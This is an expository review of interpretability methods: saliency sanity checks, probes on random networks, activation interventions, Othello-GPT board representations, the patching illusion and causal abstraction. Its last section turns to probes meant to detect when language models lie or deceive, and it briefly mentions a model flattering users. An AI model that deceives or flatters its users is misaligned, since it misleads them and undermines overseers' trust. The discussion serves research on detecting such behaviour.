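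A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet several interpretability methods give plausible results on such networks, much as an fMRI analysis found active voxels in a dead salmon. The salmon's active voxels were noise and disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons, whereas a random network's activations carry information about its input. Collecting more data therefore makes the findings firmer.

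### Attribution maps of a scrambled network

Researchers usually display attributions for an image as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the largest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input. After each step they made new maps for the same photographs. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear.

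Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map of the bird even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients fell in between. The correlation between its old and new scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but this was mainly because the signs had changed, and the outline of the bird was still visible.

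The methods can find structure in untrained networks because their calculations carry over structure from the input image. Integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so for a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, only the digit can show up, whatever the weights are. Guided backpropagation gives maps much like those of an edge detector, a routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the link between gradients and edges with a one-layer network that slides a small filter across an image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby units are active. In a uniform patch, the nearby units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there and differs only at edges.

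A method that fails this test may still depend on the model in other settings. If a photograph contains a single object, a good map for the trained network and a useless map for the random one may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents a modified test, in which each image contains several objects and different networks learn to recognise different ones. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the object that determined the label. Plain gradients passed both versions. This fits the results in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), where every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomising the weights.

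### Probing encoders that nobody trained

Probes also succeed on random networks. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tested encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector. Some encoders had random weights, while others were trained on tasks such as translation. All received word vectors learned from other text. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one architecture and for a simple average of the word vectors with no encoder.

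| Property of the sentence | Most common answer (%) | Averaged word vectors (%) | Random encoder (%) | Encoder trained on English–French translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Overall structure, out of 20 types | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

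Training the encoder barely improved the results for tense. The word vectors already distinguish past from present verbs, and most verbs in a sentence share a tense. In 95 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb had the most common tense in its sentence. For word content, training made the results much worse, presumably because a network trained to translate can discard details that a random network retains.

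*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten practical tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. Training helped more where word order mattered. When a probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, it scored 62.9 per cent with the best random encoder and 69.4 per cent with SkipThought, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

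These encoders used trained word vectors, but Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed a completely untrained network. When trained on all the labelled sentences, its probes were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained model for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for a much finer set of grammatical tags. When trained on 1 per cent of the sentences, they did worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probes were identifying each word and its neighbours, then memorising which tags went with which combinations. In support of this, they found that probes could identify neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained model.

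*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests linear probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. The probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using activations averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For predicting parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

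A third experiment in the paper used the model Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the initial word vectors accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. When the later layers had random weights, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training contributed something, but the initial word vectors already contained much of the geographic information.

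### Good labels for random features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and from the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored automatically generated labels for them. As a control, they fed the trained model noise instead of word vectors, with fresh noise each time a word occurred.

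In the largest model, feature labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, while labels for the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. Features seem to need consistent word vectors to be labelable, because the control had all the trained weights but lacked those vectors, and nobody could label its features.

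The features themselves differed from those in trained models. One feature from a model with entirely random weights responded to "Starkville", to a company called Stark Raving Solutions and to Tony Stark. Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, though "Stark" would have been a better label.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy

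H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word i. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. Features of the random models mostly stuck to one word or a few, even in late layers. So the autoencoders did find something in trained models that they did not find in random ones, but the usual score hid it. Results may also differ outside language. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

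### What random layers preserve

Multiplying a vector by random weights scrambles it, but scrambling need not destroy anything. The film-review vector (3, 1, 2) equals 1 × (3, 1, 0) plus 2 × (0, 0, 1). For any matrix W,

W(3, 1, 2) = 1 × W(3, 1, 0) + 2 × W(0, 0, 1)

A dictionary that contains the two transformed directions can therefore rebuild the scrambled vector using the same two entries at the same strengths. If the second entry responded to slang before, it still does. Similarly, if W has an inverse, a probe with weights (W⁻¹)ᵀw gives the same scores on the scrambled vectors as a probe with weights w gives on the original ones.

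Real layers also have nonlinear steps, which break this exact equality but can make properties easier for a probe to detect. Wieting and Kiela cite a theorem by Thomas Cover. Roughly, classes that no linear classifier can separate are more likely to become separable after a nonlinear mapping into a space with many more dimensions. For example, no linear classifier can detect whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. But if a layer adds a unit h that is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals 1 exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. A random layer with thousands of units will probably contain some that behave roughly like h. When Wieting and Kiela enlarged one random encoder from 4,096 numbers per sentence to 24,576, its accuracy at classifying questions rose from 87.9 to 92.2 per cent, slightly above InferSent's 90.8.

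Random networks may also add structure. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, passing vectors through a random two-layer network made them easier to rebuild from a few features, even when the vectors were pure noise. The team leaves open whether added structure or structure preserved from the input explains more of the results for language models.

### Four ways to go wrong

A revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds. Estimation error comes from limited data, as with the salmon's sixteen voxels. Misspecification means that none of the explanations considered fits well, however much data there is. For example, if the only explanations considered are cut-offs on single activations of the film-review classifier, none of them will sort all four reviews.

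Non-identifiability means that two or more admissible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The last failure occurs when a researcher claims something other than what she measured, as when she treats a probe's accuracy on BERT as a measure of what BERT learned.

The paper makes identifiability precise by treating interpretability as a task with three parts: a range of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. The expected error of an explanation e is

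L(e) = E[D(q, e)]

where D(q, e) is the difference between the network's true answer to question q and the answer that e predicts, and the average runs over the questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researcher has decided in advance to ignore.

According to the paper, non-identifiability causes most of the field's false discoveries. For the random networks, a mismatch seems the more natural diagnosis, since the probes' accuracy was unambiguous, but the two problems are connected. A high score on the trained network fits both "BERT learned this" and "the words already contained this", and a score from a random network helps to separate these explanations.

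### Underspecified or overdetermined

Explanations can be unidentifiable for two different reasons. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to show which explanation is right. For example, two sentiment probes fit the film-review classifier's four reviews equally well but disagreed about a fifth. The main remedy is to restrict which explanations to allow, but a restriction is an assumption, and the researcher should report it as one.

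A network's output is overdetermined when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce it alone. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals X and concludes that A produces it. Another researcher switches off A and concludes that B does. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between them, because they are equally simple.

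Different interventions can rule out some of these explanations. If someone sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the one that includes both. The remedy is to run more interventions, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the mechanisms. Until someone finds them, we can only report that either unit is enough.

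### A test against random networks

Suppose a probe for sentiment scores 80 per cent on a trained network, where guessing would score 50. A researcher then makes 99 copies of the network with random weights, trains the same kind of probe on each, and gets an average of 70 per cent. The trained network's score is 30 points above chance but only 10 above the average for the random networks, so 20 of the 30 points would have been there without any training.

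Whether 10 points is more than luck depends on how much the random networks vary, which the average doesn't show. One can calculate a p-value by ranking the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least 80%) / (99 + 1)

If the trained network were another random one, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th (ignoring ties), so it would come first one time in a hundred. If no random network reaches 80 per cent, p is 0.01. If four do, p is 0.05, and if twelve do, it is 0.13, even though the random networks average 70 per cent in every case. The number of random networks sets the smallest possible p-value, and twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

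If the researcher tests every layer, she runs into the same problem as the salmon study, where many tests produce false positives. With twelve layers and a threshold of 0.05 for each, at least one false positive is quite likely. Dividing the threshold by twelve gives about 0.004, but 99 random networks can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so she would need at least 239. She could instead run a single test on the score from each network's best layer, which requires fewer random networks.

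She also has to decide what to randomise. If she randomises everything, a trained network could pass because of its word vectors alone. If she keeps the word vectors and randomises the later layers, as in the experiment on place names, she tests what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, among other options, rotating the activations at random. A linear probe can rotate its weights to match, so a rotation would be useless as a null model for it, but it is a sensible null model for a claim that individual units are meaningful.

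### What a pass leaves open

If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that is evidence that training made the property easier to extract. Like any probing result, it doesn't show that the network uses the property. The probe could still be detecting a correlated property, such as a review's length, which training may also have made easier to extract. The comparison also doesn't settle what the network's representations are about.

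The failure for sentiment doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment or learned nothing about it. The probes used 1,000 sentences and averaged over every word, so a modest improvement might not have stood out from the variation among random copies. BERT's advantage over those copies did tend to grow in later layers. The paper similarly notes that the layers that failed for parts of speech still contain that information, much of which comes from the word vectors.

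### Is more statistics the answer?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to several possible objections to its approach. One is that each failure belongs to a particular method and that better methods will fix it. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding a random baseline, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Realists might object that a network implements one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't deny this, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles the algorithm out. It also accepts simplicity as a reason to prefer one explanation, but notes that simplicity can't choose between A and B in the network with two sufficient units.

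Bordt and colleagues propose treating explanations as descriptive statistics of the function a network computes, without a causal model. This approach works for questions about what the network does on ordinary inputs. It doesn't cover claims that a component carries out a certain step, because such claims imply something about what would happen if a researcher changed that component.

Engineers who judge an explanation by whether it is useful have a reason to compare trained networks with random ones, although they raise the most serious objection to doing so. An alarm that catches errors is worth having even if one built on a random network would catch as many. But if it would, the engineer could skip the training. It took a comparison with a random encoder to show that SkipThought's month of training had given it no advantage on average.

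The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That seems right, as long as the researcher runs the test before reporting a hypothesis as a finding.

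## Does intervening on activations show what a model represents?

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training made a property easier to decode. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Besides activation patching, which copies in a value from another input, researchers commonly use ablation and steering. Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the whole activation vector h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.

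A probe compares activations across inputs, so it can use anything that varies along with the property it is meant to detect. An intervention changes only the activation while the input stays fixed, so any change in the output must result from changing that activation.

The effect also depends on the new value. In the film-review classifier, the first review has activations (3, 1, 2) and a score of 2, and any score above zero counts as favourable.

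| Intervention on the first review | New vector | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first activation to zero | (0, 1, 2) | −1 |
| Set it to its average over the four reviews | (3.5, 1, 2) | 2.5 |
| Patch it from the third review, which is unfavourable | (4, 1, 2) | 3 |
| Patch it from the fourth review, also unfavourable | (1, 1, 2) | 0 |
| Steer the vector by 2 × (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 2) | −2 |

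The first four rows show that the classifier uses its first unit, but their results differ on whether the favourable verdict depends on it. Patching from the third review even raises the score, because that review contains more praise. An intervention therefore needs a suitable comparison, as an attribution needs a suitable baseline.

Steering can also push activations further than any real input would. If a very strong push changes the output, that shows the direction can influence the model, but it may not do so on real inputs.

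### Removing grammar from BERT

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, is ablation of a property instead of a unit. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, remove the directions it relies on, and train another classifier on what is left. They repeat this until a classifier does hardly better than always giving the most common answer. Removing one direction u of length 1 from a vector h gives

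h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the film-review classifier, removing the direction (1, −1, 0), scaled to length 1, turns (3, 1, 2) into (2, 2, 2) and (4, 6, 2) into (5, 5, 2). Every review then scores zero. Removing (0, 0, 1) changes no scores. The method therefore correctly shows that the classifier uses sentiment but not age group.

BERT is harder because the classifiers keep finding new directions. Removing fine-grained parts of speech meant removing 585 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions. Removing so many could easily destroy other information, so Elazar and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of random directions. They also tried to restore the property by attaching a code for the correct label to each damaged vector and retraining the layer that predicts words. For parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy rose from 12 per cent to 93, close to the original 94. For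 grammatical relations such as subject and object, it rose from 7 per cent to only 74, so the removal had probably destroyed other information as well.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) later found that the problem was worse than this. It reran the original method alongside two more precise ones. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which runs from the average vector of all the other labels to the average vector of that label. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear classifier could use, with less damage to the rest of the vector. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word after each removal. Before any removal, it did so 94.1 per cent of the time.

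| Method | Directions removed | After removing parts of speech (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

In the rerun, removing random directions with the original method did more harm than removing information about parts of speech, so that method gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The same was true for grammatical relations. The precise methods do give such evidence, because removing random directions with them barely affected the model. They therefore support the original conclusion about parts of speech, but lower the estimated loss from about 82 percentage points to between 23 and 29.

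### A board inside a language model

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers found a representation with a probe and then edited it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's colour can depend on many earlier moves.

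Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this model on 20 million randomly played games, each given only as a list of squares in the order of play. The model's moves are almost always legal.

The team then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for the best linear probe on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained model, but above 25 per cent on the random network. The larger probes therefore could not have been computing the board themselves from information that a random network preserves.

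To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black disc there. Each step of the adjustment was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activation vector, L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the size of the step. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the true board. In one example, the edited disc went back to its old colour in the very next layer. The team therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers.

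If the model uses the board, then after the edit it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. If there were ten such moves, the team took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the missing legal ones, so each wrong prediction counted twice. Over 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, which is about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

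They also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorization can't easily explain this drop, since no training game could have paired such a board with its legal moves.

The same edits can serve as a kind of attribution. The team altered each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's chosen move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a second model, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to imitate strategic play.

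### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

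The two labellings contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no linear classifier can combine two facts in this way. The linear probes' poor results therefore reflected the researchers' choice of labels more than the model. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of projecting our preconceptions.

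The new code also made editing easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the gradient method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Adding one fixed direction gives the researcher far less freedom than searching for any activations that satisfy a nonlinear probe, so its success is better evidence that the model reads the board from those directions.

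*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports the simpler code, which labels discs "mine" and "theirs". It compares Othello probes with predictions based on where players placed their discs, without any later changes of colour. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than these predictions, while the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" achieved 92 per cent of the possible improvement over them.

### How much of the board?

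Some results suggest that the model sometimes predicts moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer in which every square was right with the earliest in which the predicted moves were right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were sometimes right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Yet editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still worked, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model may have a shortcut for positions with few empty squares while also using the board.

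The Othello model's representation of the board may come from many rules of thumb. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", which is sometimes wrong and has to be corrected by later layers.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models that predict legal moves also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a small number of games with these labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should not systematically give the same label to different positions. They scored models on each of these two properties from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer,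 the type of network behind Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second when it had already learned to predict Othello moves. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The pretrained models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. This is compatible with the editing experiments, which measured only legal moves. Those experiments show that Othello-GPT uses information about particular squares to work out legal moves, but not that it has a general-purpose representation of the board that it would use for other tasks.

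The evidence from other models is mixed. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the original work to seven language models and supports the view that they learn the board layout. Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found little connection between a chess model's moves and the board that a probe recovered from it. They trained 24 models and played against them with opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. One opponent always chose the legal move that made the probe's board least accurate, which should have been an effective attack if the model relied on that board.

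Against a model trained on ten million random games, the attack led to an illegal move in 54 per cent of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67 per cent. In most successful attacks, the model's move was also illegal on the board the probe decoded, so the probe had the relevant squares right even though the model moved illegally. But Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. A model might use the board in its middle layers and keep a copy in the last layer that no longer has any effect. They also changed the moves in the game, not the activations, so their test is less direct than the Othello edits.

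Even a successful edit may not identify a unique direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on several versions of Othello with different rules. Adding directions from a probe trained on one version changed the predicted board in another version almost as well as adding that version's own directions. This held even when the two sets were only moderately similar.

### The patching illusion

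Makelov and colleagues (2023) described a more serious problem, which is that patching along a direction can make a network seem to use a property that it does not use. For example, a layer might have two activations. The first is 1 for favourable texts and −1 for unfavourable ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 for every ordinary text, so the output is 0 whatever the text's sentiment.

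A researcher now patches from a favourable text, (1, 0), into an unfavourable one, (−1, 0). She doesn't replace the whole vector, only its component along a direction u of length 1:

h_new = h + [(h_source − h)·u] u

If u points along the diagonal, it is (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two vectors is (2, 0), and its component along u is √2. Multiplying this by u gives (1, 1), so the new vector is

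(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1. Patching in the other direction gives (0, −1) and an output of −1. A probe along the diagonal would also separate favourable from unfavourable texts perfectly. The diagonal therefore seems to pass tests for both encoding and use, although sentiment never affects the output when the model runs normally.

The mistake is easy to make because researchers often search for the direction with the largest effect. If u is at an angle θ to the first axis, patching along u changes the output by 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ. This is zero along either axis and greatest at 45 degrees, so the search would select the misleading direction.

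Patching along each axis separately would expose the problem, because neither patch would change the output. The first activation has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 in both texts. No real text produces the vector (0, 1), which is another warning sign. Makelov and colleagues found such illusions in language models as well as in invented examples. They recommended checking whether an effect depends on combining an inactive part of the network with a part that doesn't affect the output.

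Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. The recommended check would then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how the original team had trained and evaluated its interventions. If they are right, an explanation that fails the check can still be correct. The example with two activations still shows that a change in the output is not enough to establish an explanation.

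### When something else takes over

Interventions can also miss a component that matters. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from Chinchilla, a language model with 7 billion weights, while it recalled facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the total effect of removing the layer while the rest of the model could respond. The total effect was often much smaller because other layers compensated, typically restoring about 70 per cent of the original output. They called this compensation the hydra effect.

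For example, if a layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score and later layers make up 7 of them when that layer is removed, the score falls by only 3 points. Someone who looked only at the final score would think the layer contributes less than a third of what it actually does. The model did not learn to compensate this way from having parts randomly switched off during training, a common technique that would encourage backup pathways.

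A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats backup pathways as a case of overdetermination, like the network in which either of two units was enough. One remedy is to intervene in several places at once, as Li and colleagues did. Another is to intervene after the last layer, so that no later layer can compensate. Elazar and colleagues did this when they removed information about phrase boundaries from the vectors that feed directly into BERT's word prediction.

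### Too many explanations

Researchers often use interventions to find a circuit, a part of the network that can produce some behaviour without the rest. Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour usually has only one circuit. They trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

No stage produced a unique explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations, depending on which activations one reads as "true". Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not help, because several algorithms matched the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that exhaustive searches of this kind find incompatible explanations even for random networks.

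These were toy networks, and a large model trained on varied data might leave fewer candidates. But Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons could produce the same change in a language model's answer, which suggests that the problem persists in larger models. Researchers can check every candidate only in small networks, so they may have missed alternatives in large ones.

Causal abstraction is meant to set a stricter standard. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. She then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3. For 4, 5 and 6, it is 9. Replacing S in the first run with its value from the second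 would change the result from 6 to 12. If patching the corresponding activations also makes the network answer 12, and the network matches the algorithm in this way for many pairs of inputs, the network seems to compute S.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. Meeting this standard with such a map therefore can't show which algorithm a network uses. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer. Another is that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

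In the sum example, the activations identify the input, so the map can assign the right value of S to every ordinary run even if the network never computes S. When the researcher combines S = 9 from one run with c = 3 from another, the map has to translate this combination back into activations. Ordinary runs may not determine that translation, so the map can be built to give activations that happen to produce 12, and the test then succeeds because the answer is built into the map.

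Sutter and colleagues also showed this with language models that had random weights. The models could not work out which of two people in a sentence received something, but a sufficiently flexible map made them match an algorithm for that task in 100 per cent of the tests.

The theorem doesn't apply if the maps must be linear, as most researchers require. But that requirement assumes something about how networks store information, and the assumption needs its own support. Causal abstraction therefore fits the weak version of the inobservability thesis, since interventions support one algorithm over others only given a view about which maps are reasonable. In Othello-GPT, a simple linear code works for all the squares, which gives the linearity assumption some support.

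### Thoughts a model can do without

Aswal and colleagues intervened in several ways on latent reasoning models such as Coconut. Coconut needed its latent vectors for arithmetic but hardly at all for graph problems. The effect of removing the vectors also varied among models. Removal cut CODI's accuracy at arithmetic from 41.8 to 25.6 per cent but left its accuracy on graph problems at 80.0 per cent. In a version of Coconut trained with its curriculum stages in a partly random order, removal raised accuracy at arithmetic from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent, so the vectors clearly affected the answers but on balance made them worse.

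Patching gave similar results. The team ran a model on one problem and patched its latent vectors into a run on another problem with a different answer. On graph problems, this did not restore the first answer at all. On arithmetic, patching all the vectors at once restored much of Coconut's and CODI's original output, even though the rest of the input came from the second problem.

Coconut could do without the vectors on graph problems, but large changes to them could still alter its answers. The team identified the directions along which small changes most affected the model's error, and multiplied each vector's component in those directions by up to 100. This changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did.

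The arithmetic results show why experiments that amplify directions need a control. Amplifying the chosen directions changed the answers about as often as amplifying random ones. Removing the chosen directions, however, made every model worse, while removing random ones had no effect. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions can put a model into states it would not normally enter, and that an effect on behaviour doesn't prove a particular mechanism. Their models were also small and trained separately for each task.

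### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried this method on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that was used in early home computers and that people already understood. They had it run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn.

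Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all of them. Some of the rest were essential to just one game. The engineers who designed the chip know that its transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits. Calling one of these transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, because the game only needed an operation that the others could do without.

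The lesions identified parts that the game used, but it would be a mistake to treat the name of the affected behaviour as a description of what the part does or represents. An interpretability researcher risks the same mistake by labelling a unit "flattery" because a model stops flattering its users when the unit is removed.

### What a well-made intervention adds

The Othello edits are much more informative than the transistor lesions because they test a prediction about what the model will do, instead of only recording that something went wrong. The rules of the game determine in advance which moves each edit should make legal, and the model's predictions change to match. Damage to an unrelated part of the model would be very unlikely to have that effect on thousands of boards. An intervention is also more convincing if the new activations resemble ones that real inputs produce, if random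 changes of the same size have less effect, and if several methods agree.

Such an intervention can provide strong evidence that a model uses a property, which a probe alone cannot do. It can also help test the condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adapt Harding's three conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and test this one by patching in information that should make a model mistake an input for one with the property. After an edit to its activations, Othello-GPT predicts moves that are illegal on the real board but legal on the altered one, as if it were mistaken about a disc.

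But calling this a mistake about a disc assumes that the activation represents a disc. If the edit concerns C4, the activation could represent that the disc on C4 belongs to the current player, or it could represent only which squares can come next in a list of moves. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, where the ownership of C4 matters only through the moves it allows, so both interpretations predict the same response to every edit.

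The experiments by Vafa and colleagues can help narrow down what a model represents, since a model that treats different boards with the same legal moves as the same probably doesn't keep track of the whole board. But they can't show whether the information it does keep is about a game or about text, and Nanay's argument from manipulation has the same limit.

The theories of content give different answers. A teleological theorist would look at the model's training, which rewarded predicting the next entry in a list, though success depended on tracking the colours of discs. Egan would look at the researcher's purpose, so "the disc on C4 is mine" is a good description for someone explaining why the model plays legally. The edits are compatible with both views.

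## Do probes for truth and deception find what a model believes?

In Othello, the rules determine how a model's moves should change when researchers edit its representation of the board, but no such rules connect a belief to behaviour. Someone who learns that a bridge is closed might take another road, warn a friend or send a rival towards it, depending on what she wants. Beliefs are therefore harder to test by intervention than board positions, and researchers who hope to detect lying in models have mostly used probes.

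Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, explain why representing truth could help a model predict the next word. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this a misconception, while one that states the opposite is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that can distinguish the two cases will predict better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this in a one-layer model, using data in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. In such data, however, true statements also tend to come from reliable texts, so a direction representing either truth or the text's reliability would improve predictions.

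### What else could a truth probe detect?

A probe trained on true and false statements, like any probe, may detect a property that merely correlates with its labels. The table lists some properties that could be mistaken for truth and the inputs that would distinguish them from truth.

| What the probe may detect | Inputs that separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Probable wording | "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false but ends with the most probable country |
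| Closely associated words | "Paris is not in Japan", which is true although Paris and Japan are not closely associated |
| Common opinion | Popular misconceptions and little-known facts |
| What the current speaker believes | Answers from a model playing a flat-earther |
| Obedience to instructions | A correct answer in the wrong format |
| An instruction to deceive | Lies that nobody asked the model to tell |

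Common opinion is especially hard to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers need statements they can confidently label true or false, and most people agree with nearly all of those labels. A truth probe would be most useful on disputed questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage increases unemployment, but these have no agreed labels to test it against.

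### Statements about cities and animals

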